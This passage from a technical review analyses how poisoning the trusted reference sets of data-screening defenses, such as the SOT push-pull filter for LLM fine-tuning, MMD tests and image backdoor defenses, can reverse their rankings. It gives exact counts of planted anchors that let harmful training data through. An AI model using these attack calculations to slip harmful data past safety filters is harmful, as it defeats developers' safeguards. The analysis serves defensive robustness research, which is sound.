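for any candidate data Q. K is 1 for the Gaussian kernel and for the Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/σ), so the limit is 1.41ε. It also holds for replacement, because swapping one of n examples moves the average feature vector by at most √(2K)/n. In a safe reference of 50 examples, one planted example can change the MMD by at most 0.028, and five by at most 0.141. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier (2021), in *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation*, give a looser limit of 2ε that also covers kernels with negative values.

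Suppose all the clean examples are at 0 on a line and the attacker plants 10% of the reference at some distance from them. The table shows how far this moves the reference from its clean version, using a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1. (The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.)

| Distance of planted examples | Shift in W₁ | Shift in MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.089 |
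| 3 | 0.3 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.141 |

Moving the planted examples farther away has almost no effect on MMD once they are beyond a distance of about 3. This is an advantage over an unbounded Wasserstein distance, but not over SOT's transport cost, which is also bounded. With either MMD or SOT's transport cost, an attacker who controls 10% of the reference set can change the distance by at most 10% of its full range.

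The limit also assumes that the defender fixes the kernel in advance, but in practice people often set the bandwidth from the data. The *regMMD* package (Alquier and Gerber, 2025) does this by default with the median heuristic, which bases the bandwidth on the median distance between pairs of points. If an attacker controls more than about 29% of a sample, more than half of all pairs include a planted example. The attacker can then make the median distance as large as they like, and a huge bandwidth makes all texts look alike to the kernel.

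### How many planted examples does sampling noise hide?

Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier study a way of fitting a model to data, which is to pick the distribution with the smallest MMD from the sample. Suppose the clean data really does come from one of the distributions under consideration. With n independent examples, Huber contamination and a kernel between −1 and 1, the expected MMD between the fitted distribution and the true one is at most

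4ε + 2/√n

The second term comes from sampling and would be there without an attacker. The first term stays comparable to it as long as ε is at most about 1/√n, or about √n planted examples. That is about 7 examples in a reference set of 50 (14%) and about 71 in a set of 5,000 (1.4%). The larger set can therefore absorb ten times as many planted examples, but they make up a much smaller share of it.

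This √n rule gives only the error's order of magnitude, so seven planted examples among 50 can still do harm. In the formula, they contribute 0.56 and sampling contributes 0.28. An attacker can also choose the direction of the shift, whereas sampling error is random. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the source, collecting more data doesn't help much. At ε = 10%, going from 50 to 5,000 examples cuts the sampling term from 0.28 to 0.028 but leaves the contamination term at 0.4.

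The same noise can hide an attack from the defender. If an attacker planted seven examples in the safe reference, a defender who measured the MMD between that reference and 50 fresh, clean examples might well see nothing unusual.

In high dimensions, the most distant planted points do less damage than some closer ones. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier consider using MMD to estimate the center of a normal distribution in d dimensions. MMD effectively ignores planted points that are very far away, and points near the center do little harm. Planted points do the most damage about √d standard deviations from the center, where they blend in with most of the clean points. If a fraction ε of the data is planted there, the estimate shifts by roughly ε√d standard deviations. With 100 dimensions and ε = 10%, that is a full standard deviation, whereas the contamination error of the best possible method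 doesn't grow with d. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier treat this as essentially one bad case and expect MMD to do well against most other contamination.

### Medians of block averages

Some kernels have no upper limit, including polynomial kernels and many kernels for comparing strings. With these, a single outlier can ruin an ordinary MMD estimate. Lerasle, Szabó and colleagues (2019), in *MONK*, solve this with the median-of-means idea that Staerman and colleagues later applied to transport. MMD can be written as the largest difference in average score between two samples, over all scoring functions f of length at most 1 in the kernel's feature space. MONK splits both samples into blocks and replaces that difference with a median:

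max over f of median over blocks of [average of f over the block from P − average of f over the block from Q]

In one experiment, Lerasle and colleagues drew between 200 and 2,000 points from each of two normal distributions, then replaced five points in each sample with outliers, set to 2,000 in one sample and 4,000 in the other. With a quadratic kernel, the outliers ruined the ordinary estimate but not MONK's. With a Gaussian kernel, the ordinary estimate was already resistant, and a fast version of MONK did about as well. A defense that uses a bounded kernel therefore has much less need for MONK. This includes defenses that use a polynomial kernel on embeddings scaled to length 1, because the kernel is bounded on those embeddings.

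MONK's error is guaranteed to shrink as 1/√N, where N is the size of each sample, as long as fewer than half the blocks contain a corrupted example. The number of blocks must stay below N/2, so the method can resist corruption of up to about 25% of the data. But the theorem also requires at least 288 · ln(1/η) blocks, where η is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 95% confidence, it requires 863 blocks and therefore more than 1,700 examples per sample. With 50 examples, the confidence can't exceed about 8%. The error bound also has large constants, so with 5,000 examples per sample and 10% of them corrupted, it can exceed 1.41, the largest MMD that a Gaussian kernel allows.

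*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) shows when median-of-means suits the task of estimating the average of ordinary numbers under replacement contamination. If we know only that the clean data has finite variance, the unavoidable error is of the order of √ε standard deviations, and median-of-means achieves it. If the data has light tails, meaning extreme values are very rare, other methods do better. The table leaves out constant factors.

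| Clean data | Method | Error | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | Median-of-means (optimal) | √ε | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Light tails | Median-of-means | ε^(2/3) | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Light tails | Trimmed mean (optimal) | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The weakness comes from skewed data, whose median differs from its average. Larger blocks reduce this bias, but each is also more likely to contain a planted example, so the best number of blocks depends on ε and the type of data. Scores from a bounded kernel can't be extreme, so contamination shifts their plain average by at most ε times their range.

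### A test with a raised threshold

The usual permutation test for MMD does not account for contamination. Given enough data, it detects any difference between two samples, including one caused by a few planted examples. Liu and Briol (2024) found the same lack of robustness in kernel tests that compare a sample with a model rather than with another sample.

Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, offer a simple correction, which they call dcMMD. The user first chooses r, the largest number of corrupted examples that the test should withstand. Reshuffling the pooled data, as in the usual test, gives a value q that only 5% of the shuffled MMDs exceed. dcMMD reports a difference only if

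observed MMD > q + 2r√(2K)/n

where n is the size of the smaller sample. With r = εn, the added margin is 2ε√(2K). Corruption can raise the observed MMD by up to ε√(2K), and in the worst case it can lower the shuffled values by the same amount, so the margin has to cover both. The chance of a false alarm then stays at or below 5% for any sample size and any attack on up to r examples.

How much contamination can the test tolerate and still detect a real difference? Take a true MMD of 0.3 with K = 1. This would be the gap if two safe texts had an average similarity of 0.8, two harmful texts also 0.8, and a safe and a harmful text 0.755, since 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.755 = 0.09 = 0.3². With a very large sample, shuffling spreads the planted examples evenly and q is close to zero. But the attacker can also use the planted examples to shrink the observed MMD by up to ε√2. Detection is certain only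 if

0.3 − ε√2 > 2ε√2

which gives ε < 0.3/(3√2), or about 7.1%. Leaving out the attacker's power to shrink the MMD would give 10.6%, which is too optimistic. The paper's general condition, which also allows for the attacker raising the shuffled values, gives a more cautious 5.3%.

In a reference set of 50 examples, 7.1% would be three planted examples, and sampling error lowers that number further. With the similarities above and a large candidate file, the shuffled values would typically be around 0.06, which leaves room for about two planted examples.

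At ε = 50%, the margin equals √(2K), the largest possible MMD, so the test can never detect a difference. The test is therefore useless against an attacker who shifts every example slightly, because r would have to equal n.

Schrab and Kim prove that dcMMD is optimal up to a constant factor. It detects any MMD above a constant multiple of 1/√n or r/n, whichever is larger, and no test can reliably detect much smaller ones. When r is below about √n, the same threshold as in the √n rule, robustness increases the smallest detectable MMD by at most a constant factor.

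Another experiment used two samples of 1,000 film reviews, with each review represented by counts of 3,330 words. When some reviews in one sample were replaced with random counts, the ordinary test reported a difference every time. With r set to 100, 200 or 300, dcMMD did not report a difference when up to r reviews were corrupted. It often did not report one well beyond r either, because random counts are a milder attack than the worst case the margin allows for.

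dcMMD's margin prevents false alarms, but in screening, an attacker who poisons the safe reference usually wants harmful data to pass, and a higher threshold makes that easier. At ε = 10%, the margin is 0.283, and the attacker could shrink the gap of 0.3 to as little as 0.159, so dcMMD could miss the harmful file. With plenty of data and a clean candidate file, a defender could instead use a fixed threshold of ε√2. A file from the safe source would measure at most ε√2 from the contaminated reference, and one from the harmful source at least 0.3 − ε√2, so the ranges don't overlap if ε is below 10.6%. The defender would lose dcMMD's guarantee for small samples but could tolerate some contamination.

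### What if the defender knows ε?

Even a defender who knew ε exactly and had unlimited data could not work out the true MMD from a contaminated reference. If the observed MMD is 0.3, K is 1 and ε is 5%, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.37, unless other information narrows the range. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data determine only an interval.

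*Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data* (Nafshi and Makar, 2023) gives the tightest possible interval for the MMD when part of one sample has been wrongly placed in the other. In the paper's example, patients with undiagnosed heart attacks are counted as healthy. Harmful texts that annotators labeled safe would be a similar case. The ends of the interval are the smallest and largest MMDs that can result from moving the right number of examples back.

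There are too many combinations to check, with more than two million ways to choose even five examples out of 50. Nafshi and Makar instead rank the examples by how much more they resemble the other sample than their own. They then move the top-ranked examples to find the upper end of the interval, or the bottom-ranked ones to find the lower end. For larger ε, they do this in several small steps. On three datasets, the intervals were tight and rarely missed the true value. More data makes the ends of the interval more precise but doesn't shrink it to a single value. The interval can be wider if an attacker can write new examples, rather than being limited to misfiled ones.

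A similar calculation applies to deletion. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (Zeng, Adams and Bodenham, 2024) bounds the MMD over all the values the missing data could have had. The resulting test controls false alarms regardless of why data is missing, and in simulations it typically had good power with 5% to 10% missing. But it requires the number of missing examples, and an attacker who deletes part of a reference set is unlikely to leave gaps that reveal it.

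If ε is unknown, the data can provide a lower bound on it but not an upper bound. *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (Inouzhe, 2026) uses a trimmed MMD, the kernel version of the robust transport distance of Nietert and colleagues, which discards a share α of each distribution. The trimmed MMD is zero exactly when α is at least the total variation distance (TV), so testing increasing values of α gives a lower bound on TV that is valid at any sample size. In a comparison of hospital patients who did and did not receive a heart catheter, the method showed with 95% confidence that TV was above 0.35. Inouzhe also proves that there is no useful upper bound without further assumptions. A defender who compared a suspect reference with fresh clean data could therefore prove that at least a certain share was contaminated, but never that the reference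 was clean.

Checking some examples by hand provides the missing information. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) assumes that every example in a contaminated pool has a rough score for how likely it is to be genuine, and that someone has checked a small random subset without error. The estimator weights the pool by the scores, then uses the checked examples to correct the weighted sums. Suppose the scores imply that 4,800 of 5,000 examples are genuine, but in a random check of 200 they overcount by four. Scaling up by 25 gives an overcount of 100, so the corrected figure is 4,700. Applying the same correction to the kernel sums recovers the clean MMD as the number of checks grows, even if the scores are badly wrong, though bad scores make the estimate noisier. This could save a lot of work with a harmful reference set of 5,000 examples,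 but with only 50 safe examples it would be simpler to check them all.

### A weak kernel leaves little margin

A bounded change in MMD can still reverse a decision if the original gap was small. The fixed threshold in the previous example works as long as ε is below the gap divided by 2√(2K). Two distributions differ only on a share TV of their mass, so their MMD is at most √(2K) times TV. The bound on ε is therefore at most TV/2, which Barni and Tondi found to be the limit for any test when an attacker replaces part of the reference.

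A kernel that separates the two sources perfectly reaches this limit. For the formal and casual texts in the earlier example, a kernel equal to 1 for two texts of the same kind and 0 otherwise gives an MMD of 0.57 and a tolerance of 20%, which is TV/2. Other kernels can have a much lower tolerance. Suppose all safe texts are at 0 on a line and all harmful ones are at 1, so TV is 1 and the limit is 50%. The defender uses a Gaussian kernel and judges a file by its MMD from the safe reference. The last column shows the contamination level at which a harmful file and a clean one have the same MMD from that reference, if the attacker plants examples at the most damaging point.

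| Kernel bandwidth | MMD between safe and harmful | Guaranteed tolerance | Actual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.41 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 31% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 7% | 14% |

At a bandwidth of 5, the most damaging place to plant examples is 5.5, well beyond the harmful texts. Examples planted at 1 would have to make up half the reference to have the same effect. Discarding outliers could help here, because the examples at 5.5 are far from every safe text. If the real safe texts were spread that widely, the planted ones would be hard to identify.

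A very narrow kernel looks ideal in the table only because all the texts of each kind are at a single point. Real texts are scattered, and if the kernel is so narrow that each text has almost no similarity to any other, the MMD between two samples is mostly noise. The kernel's shape also matters. Inouzhe found that the Laplace kernel detected fine-grained differences that a Gaussian kernel with the same bandwidth missed, although the Gaussian did slightly better in tests with several dimensions.

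## How many poisoned examples would flip the filter's decision?

With 50 examples in the safe reference, it can take one, six or 26 poisoned examples to flip the filter's decision, depending on how the filter uses the reference. A bound on the distance can't determine this number, but a simple example shows when the ranking of candidates reverses. The example's thresholds follow from the definition of each rule and are illustrative, not published findings about a real filter.

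Suppose the embeddings form two clusters, one safe and one harmful, with a cosine distance of 0.4 between them and almost none within each. As in SOT's default test, 500 of the 5,000 candidates are harmful, so the harmful share p is 10%. The 50 safe reference examples, or anchors, all start in the safe cluster. The attacker then replaces some of them with texts from the harmful cluster. Each planted anchor adds 2 percentage points to ε.

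### Averaging and nearest neighbors

The simplest filter scores each candidate by its average distance to the anchors and ranks low scores first. If a fraction ε of the anchors is planted, a safe candidate is at distance 0 from the clean anchors and 0.4 from the planted ones, so it scores 0.4ε. A harmful candidate's distances are the reverse, so it scores 0.4(1 − ε). The two scores are equal when 25 of the 50 anchors are planted (ε = 50%), and a 26th planted anchor reverses the ranking.

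A nearest-neighbor filter scores each candidate by its distance to the closest anchor. One planted anchor is enough to defeat it, because every harmful candidate then has an anchor at distance 0, just as every safe one does. The harmful and safe candidates are therefore tied, but their ranking is not reversed. If the filter breaks ties at random and keeps 80% of the candidates, it keeps about 400 of the 500 harmful ones.

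| Planted anchors | Average distance (safe / harmful candidate) | Nearest distance (safe / harmful candidate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0.40 | 0 / 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.008 / 0.392 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 0.048 / 0.352 | 0 / 0 |
| 25 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0 / 0 |
| 26 | 0.208 / 0.192 | 0 / 0 |

A filter can also average over only the k nearest anchors. A tie then requires k planted anchors, up to 25, so k sets the tolerance anywhere between the two extremes.

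Nearest-neighbor classifiers that vote behave in much the same way. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove that each poisoned training example can turn at most one vote. If the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is therefore safe from any attack on up to

⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

examples, apart from a small adjustment for ties. With one neighbor that number is zero. With 11 neighbors that all agree, it is five. Tests on images of handwritten digits in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) likewise found that robustness rose with the number of neighbors, while accuracy on clean data fell slightly.

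Averaging over all the anchors gives little weight to any minority of them. This helps the filter resist a planted minority, but it can also make the filter reject unusual, legitimate requests. Suppose five of the 50 anchors are genuine examples of such a request, in a cluster of their own at distance 0.4 from the rest. Candidates of that kind score 0.36 on average, exactly what harmful candidates score when five anchors are planted, so the filter would reject both groups.

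### Transport gives every anchor its share

SOT's pull toward the safe reference treats minorities differently, because its quota gives every anchor, planted or not, 1/50 of the candidate weight. Let h be the share of the candidate weight that sits on harmful candidates. It starts at p, because all the weights start out equal. The planted anchors demand a share ε, so the plan has to carry the difference across the gap between the clusters, and the cost is

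OT(P(w), Q) = 0.4 × |h − ε|

The filter's objective is optimal when h, the harmful share of the weight, equals ε, so optimizing it moves h from p toward ε. The filter works when ε is below p because harmful candidates lose weight, but they gain weight when ε is above p. With p at 10%, five planted anchors produce a tie and six reverse the ranking.

| Planted anchors | ε | Final weight of a harmful candidate (average = 1) | Final weight of a safe candidate |
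|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 12% | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 20% | 2.00 | 0.89 |

SOT keeps the 4,000 candidates with the highest weights, so its decision changes abruptly even though the weights change gradually. With four planted anchors, all 500 harmful candidates rank below every safe one, and the filter removes them. With six, it keeps all 500 and discards 1,000 safe candidates. Harmful examples then make up 12.5% of the training data, compared with 10% without the filter.

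A method that samples candidates in proportion to their weights would fail more gradually. *TSDS* (Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas, 2024) selects data for a task this way, using optimal transport from a few reference examples. It proves that, in one version of the method, the best plan divides each reference example's mass evenly among its K nearest candidates, where K depends on how much the user values diversity. With the two clusters and K no higher than 500, each planted anchor would put all of its 2% of the mass on harmful candidates. The harmful share of the sample would therefore be close to ε, which is 2% with one planted anchor, 10% with five and 12% with six.

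The same flip would happen with MMD. In this example, the MMD between the weighted candidates and the anchors is |h − ε| times a constant, so a filter that learned weights by minimizing MMD would also push h toward ε. A bounded kernel limits how much planted examples can change the distance, but it doesn't change where the minimum is. The threshold is at p because the filter matches the mix of the candidate data to the mix of the reference, whichever distance it uses.

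### The flip in the dual potentials

The reversal is easier to see in the dual form of optimal transport, which gives every point a number called a potential. With fᵢ for the candidates and gⱼ for the anchors,

OT(P(w), Q) = max [Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼ/50], subject to fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ Cᵢⱼ

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that fᵢ is the gradient of the distance with respect to the weight of candidate i. *Wasserstein Training of Boltzmann Machines* (2015) describes the potential as the amount that each unit of mass placed at a point adds to the distance. A candidate with a high potential increases the distance, so a filter that minimizes the distance reduces that candidate's weight.

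All safe candidates share one potential, f_safe, and all harmful ones share another, f_harm. An anchor in the same cluster as a candidate is at distance 0 from it, so its best potential is the negative of the candidate's. Substituting this in, the dual becomes

max (f_harm − f_safe)(h − ε), where the two potentials differ by at most 0.4

The maximum puts f_harm 0.4 above f_safe if h is above ε, and 0.4 below f_safe if h is below ε. Only the sign of h − ε matters, so at the start, moving from four planted anchors to six reverses the direction of the pull without changing its strength.

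Just and colleagues subtract from each potential the average of all the others, because adding weight to one candidate means taking it from the rest. With four planted anchors, the resulting gradient is +0.36 for a harmful candidate and −0.04 for a safe one. With six, the gradients are −0.36 and +0.04. Such gradients are generally exact only for small changes. In tests by Just and colleagues, they were exact for changes of about 5% to 25% of a point's mass and roughly right beyond that. In the two-cluster example, they stay exact until h reaches ε.

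With a clean reference set, this ranking can find most poisoned images. In one experiment, Just and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in 5% of 50,000 training images and ranked all 50,000 against 10,000 trusted ones. The worst-ranked 20% contained at least 80% of the poisoned images.

*Get more for less* (Kang, Just and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reversal for a harmless purpose, to choose extra training data that makes up for what a model has seen too little of. In its example, the existing data is 99% cats and 1% dogs, while the target task is half cats and half dogs. Ranking by the gradient of the transport distance selects only dogs. If the cats were safe texts and the dogs harmful ones, this would be a filter with p at 1% and ε at 50%, and it would select only harmful texts.

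### A smaller harmful share needs fewer planted anchors

Because the threshold is p, an attacker who also controls the candidate data can lower it by including fewer harmful examples.

| Harmful share of the candidate data | Planted anchors that reverse the pull |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 13 |

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a share of just 5% raised the rate of harmful answers about fivefold. An attacker satisfied with that increase would need to plant three anchors instead of six.

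Accidental contamination can also cross the threshold. Chehbouni and colleagues found that about 44% of the supposedly less harmful conversations they read were harmful. If a developer drew 50 anchors from such a source and the model did not distinguish planted from natural harm, the pull would reverse for any candidate file with a harmful share below 44%.

Suppose the attacker cares about only one topic, which makes up 1% of the candidates, or 50 texts. If these are the only harmful texts in the file, one planted anchor on that topic is enough, because it requires 2% of the weight and the topic has only 1%.

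Flipping the filter's decision is harder when the other 9% of the file is harmful data on similar topics. Suppose the topic is at distance 0.1 from the other harmful texts, and both are at distance 0.4 from the safe ones. At the start, the matching with the smallest total distance fills the planted anchor's quota with the topic's own 1% and another 1% from the other harmful texts. The potentials are then 0 for safe candidates, 0.3 for the topic and 0.4 for the other harmful texts, so the topic still loses weight, but more slowly than the other harmful texts.

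If the optimization ran to the end, the other harmful texts would have no weight and the topic would have its full 2%. Each text on the topic would then have 2.0 times the average weight, compared with 1.09 for safe candidates. But SOT stops long before that, when harmful examples still have an average weight of 0.77 in its own tests, so one planted anchor would probably not get the topic past the filter. To reverse the topic's ranking from the start, the attacker would again need six anchors, enough to exceed the whole 10% of similar harmful data.

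### Adding the push

SOT also pushes the weighted data away from the harmful reference. If that reference is clean and lies entirely in the harmful cluster, the distance to it is 0.4 × (1 − h), and the full objective at λ = 0.5 is

½ × 0.4 × |h − ε| − ½ × 0.4 × (1 − h)

When h is above ε, both terms drive it down. When h is below ε, the pull drives it up and the push drives it down with equal strength, so they cancel and the objective is flat. With six planted anchors, the push therefore stops the reversal but doesn't restore the correct ranking. All the weights stay equal, so the filter does no better than discarding 20% of the data at random.

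The ranking reverses when λ is below 0.5, because the pull then outweighs the push. Above 0.5 the push is stronger, and the ranking is correct no matter how many anchors the attacker has planted. However, in SOT's tests with clean references, safety fell sharply once λ rose above 0.5.

To reverse the push as well, the attacker would have to fill the harmful reference with benign examples. If their share is ε_M, the distance to the harmful reference becomes 0.4 × |h − (1 − ε_M)|, and the push favors harmful candidates when p is above 1 − ε_M. With p at 10%, benign examples would have to make up more than 90% of the harmful reference, or over 4,500 of its 5,000 examples.

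| | Harmful reference less than 90% benign | Harmful reference more than 90% benign |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 planted anchors | Correct ranking | No signal |
| 6 or more planted anchors | No signal | Reversed ranking |

The 90% figure depends on where the optimization starts. Suppose 60% of the harmful reference is benign. The distance to it is 0.16 with all the weight on safe candidates and 0.24 with all the weight on harmful ones. Considering only the push, an entirely harmful selection is therefore best, as it is whenever more than half the reference is benign. But with equal weights the distance is 0.12, and the nearest way to increase it is to remove weight from the harmful candidates. Gradient descent does this and ends at 0.16. The objective isn't convex, so a method with a different starting point or larger steps could end with all the weight on harmful candidates.

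### Can the push really hold the line?

The two terms cancel exactly only if the harmful candidates coincide with the harmful reference. In practice they come from different sources. Suppose the harmful reference is at distance 0.2 from the harmful candidates and 0.5 from the safe ones. The push then separates the two groups by only 0.3, while the reversed pull separates them by 0.4 in the wrong direction, so the net effect favors harmful candidates.

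An attacker who controls the candidate data has an advantage because they can plant anchors that closely resemble it, while the defender's harmful examples come from a general dataset collected in advance. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the push can't separate the safe and harmful candidates by more than the distance between them, so at λ = 0.5 it can at best cancel a reversed pull. Cosine distance doesn't always obey the triangle inequality, which can help the defender. Suppose the harmful candidates' vectors are 10° from the safe ones and the harmful reference lies another 10° beyond them. The reference is then at distance 0.015 from the harmful candidates and 0.060 from the safe ones, so the push separates the two groups by 0.045. A pull toward planted anchors that match the harmful candidates separates them by only 0.015, so the push would outweigh it.

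Experiments suggest that the push is weaker than the pull. In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, the push alone did no better than plain fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues found a smaller gap between them when they chose 20,000 texts to make GPT-2 less toxic. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic. The rate fell from 67% to 28% when they selected texts close to 2,500 clean samples, and to 39% when they selected texts far from 2,500 toxic ones. If the push is equally weak in other settings, six planted anchors could well reverse SOT's ranking rather than just erase it.

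### Smoothing, small batches and scattered texts

SOT smooths its transport plans, which makes the pull harder to reverse. In a smoothed plan, some mass crosses between the clusters even when it could stay where it is. The plan has four blocks: safe to safe, harmful to harmful, and the two crossings. Multiplying the first two blocks and dividing by the product of the crossings always gives κ = exp(2d/γ), where d is the distance between the clusters. From this, the pull reverses when

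ε > (1 + (κ − 1)p) / (1 + κ)

Without smoothing, κ is infinite and the threshold is p. With very heavy smoothing, κ is 1 and the threshold is 50%, the same as for averaging. SOT uses γ = 0.1, and the table shows the effect at p = 10%.

| Distance between the clusters | Threshold for ε | Planted anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.0% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 11.4% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 19.5% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 31.5% | 16 |

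Smoothing helps much only when the clusters are about as close together as γ. A larger γ would raise the threshold for distant clusters too, but it would make the filter worse at distinguishing kinds of legitimate requests. Just and colleagues give a formula for recovering the unsmoothed ranking from a smoothed solution, and *SAVA* (2024) adds a variable their derivation overlooked. A defender who applied such a correction would also bring back the sharp threshold at p.

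Smoothing also preserves some of the original signal, because the two terms no longer cancel completely. When the clusters are 0.4 apart and the clean harmful reference is in the same place as the harmful candidates, about 7% of the signal remains with six planted anchors and about 0.5% with ten. If the clusters were perfectly tight, even a tiny signal would put the candidates in the right order, but differences among real texts could easily obscure it.

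The threshold varies between batches because SOT works on only 200 candidates at a time. A random batch has 20 harmful candidates on average, but often a few more or fewer. Four planted anchors set the harmful candidates' target share of the weight at 8%, which corresponds to 16 candidates. About one batch in seven has fewer than 16, so at the starting weights SOT raises their weight instead of lowering it. With six planted anchors, SOT still lowers it in about one batch in seven.

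Scattered clusters further blur the point at which the decision flips, and they let the attacker succeed partially. Planted anchors mainly raise the weight of the harmful candidates closest to them, so a few of those could rank higher while the rest stay at the bottom. In the extreme case, where the pull toward a planted anchor is exact and fully optimized, one harmful text would receive the anchor's entire 2% of the weight, or 100 times the average, and the other 499 would gain nothing.

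A harmful candidate also survives the cut if 501 safe ones rank below it. The defender could prevent this by keeping fewer examples. With clean references, that seems to have little effect on performance, since SOT's combined score for safety and helpfulness stayed at about 0.8 whether it kept 10% or 90% of the data. But a stricter cut makes a reversal much worse. If the filter kept only 500 candidates and the ranking were reversed, all 500 could be harmful.

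### Detectors with a fixed cutoff

Averaging tolerates almost 50% contamination in this example because the filter compares harmful candidates with safe ones. Many detectors instead accept anything within a fixed distance of the average, which makes them easier to defeat. If the cutoff for the average distance to the anchors were 0.35, a harmful candidate would pass once 0.4(1 − ε) fell to 0.35, which happens at ε = 12.5%, so seven planted anchors would be enough.

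In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out the theory for a type of detector that security software uses to spot unusual network traffic. The detector flags anything farther than a radius r from the average, or centroid, of recent normal traffic, and it updates the centroid with the traffic it accepts. Because the detector would reject the attack at first, the attacker starts by sending points just inside the boundary, in the direction of the attack. Each point moves the centroid slightly in that direction, until the attack falls inside the boundary.

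Let D be the distance from the boundary to the attack, measured in radii. If the attacker supplies all the new data, the effort depends on what the detector forgets:

- If it remembers everything, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, where n is the original number. For D = 3 that is about 19n.
- If it keeps a fixed number n of points and the old ones fade out evenly, the attacker needs only nD, or 3n.

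Kloft and Laskov found that the attack progresses steadily even if the filter drops the stored point nearest to each new one, and that it progresses faster in high dimensions.

The situation changes if normal traffic keeps arriving and the attacker supplies only a share ε of the total. The centroid then moves by at most ε/(1 − ε) radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To succeed, the attacker therefore needs

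ε ≥ D / (1 + D)

The cutoff example gives the same answer. The harmful candidates are 0.05 beyond a cutoff of 0.35, so D is 0.143 and the formula gives 12.5%. It makes little difference whether the attacker plants the examples all at once or has to work up to them in steps.

Kloft and Laskov computed this threshold for 20 kinds of attack on web servers, with the radius set so that the detector flagged 0.1% of normal requests. The attacks lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the threshold ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. In a safe reference set of 50 examples, that would be three to eight poisoned examples. They then simulated one attack whose computed threshold was 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

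The bound assumes that the detector continues to accept normal traffic as the centroid moves. If it starts to reject some, the attacker's share of the accepted data grows and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyze a detector that stops learning when its false-alarm rate exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the bound on the centroid's movement rises only slightly, from 0.053 radii to 0.058 for an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic.

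## What happened when trusted sets were made dirty in experiments?

In experiments, as in the calculations above, the damage from a dirty trusted set depends heavily on how the defense uses the set. Some image defenses collapsed when 1% or less of their trusted examples were bad, while another kept more than half its benefit when 20% were bad. Nobody seems to have published a test of SOT with planted examples in its references.

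### Five image defenses

The most direct evidence concerns image classifiers. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defenses that need a small set of trusted images, called the base set. They ran each defense with a clean base set and again with some bad images mixed in.

Four of the defenses deal with backdoors. Zeng and colleagues used an attack called BadNets, in which the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained model works normally on other images but gives that label to images with the trigger.

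- The frequency detector looks for poisoned images by analyzing their fine and coarse patterns.
- MNTD examines a finished model and estimates whether it has a backdoor.
- Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove a backdoor from a finished model. They put a trigger on some of the base images and train the model to classify those images correctly anyway, so that it forgets the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.
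- MW-Net deals with wrong labels instead of backdoors. It weights the training images so that the resulting model does well on the base set.

In the table, attack success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. AUC is the chance that MNTD gives a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one. The baseline is guessing in the first and third rows and no defense in the others. The last column compares the improvement over the baseline when the base set is dirty to the improvement when it is clean.

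| Defense | Bad images | Measure | Baseline | Clean base set | Dirty base set | Benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poison caught | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% | None |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% | 18% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% | 26% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% | 44% |
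| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% | 56% |

The paper's abstract says these defenses deteriorate dramatically with "less than 1% poisoned points in the base set". That description fits only I-BAU, which was tested at 0.8%. The frequency detector and MNTD were tested at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse at 3% and MW-Net at 20%. The table also gives only one contamination level per defense, so it doesn't show where each defense starts to fail or how quickly its performance declines.

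The frequency detector collapsed much like the nearest-neighbor filter in the earlier example, which a single planted anchor could defeat. The detector learns what a clean image looks like from the base set. BadNets images share a trigger, so one in the base set may be enough for the detector to accept the rest. Zeng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They suggest that I-BAU is more fragile than Neural Cleanse because it puts the trigger on fewer of the base images, which leaves fewer correctly labeled examples to weaken the backdoor. A handful of poisoned images, which strengthen the backdoor, can then outweigh them.

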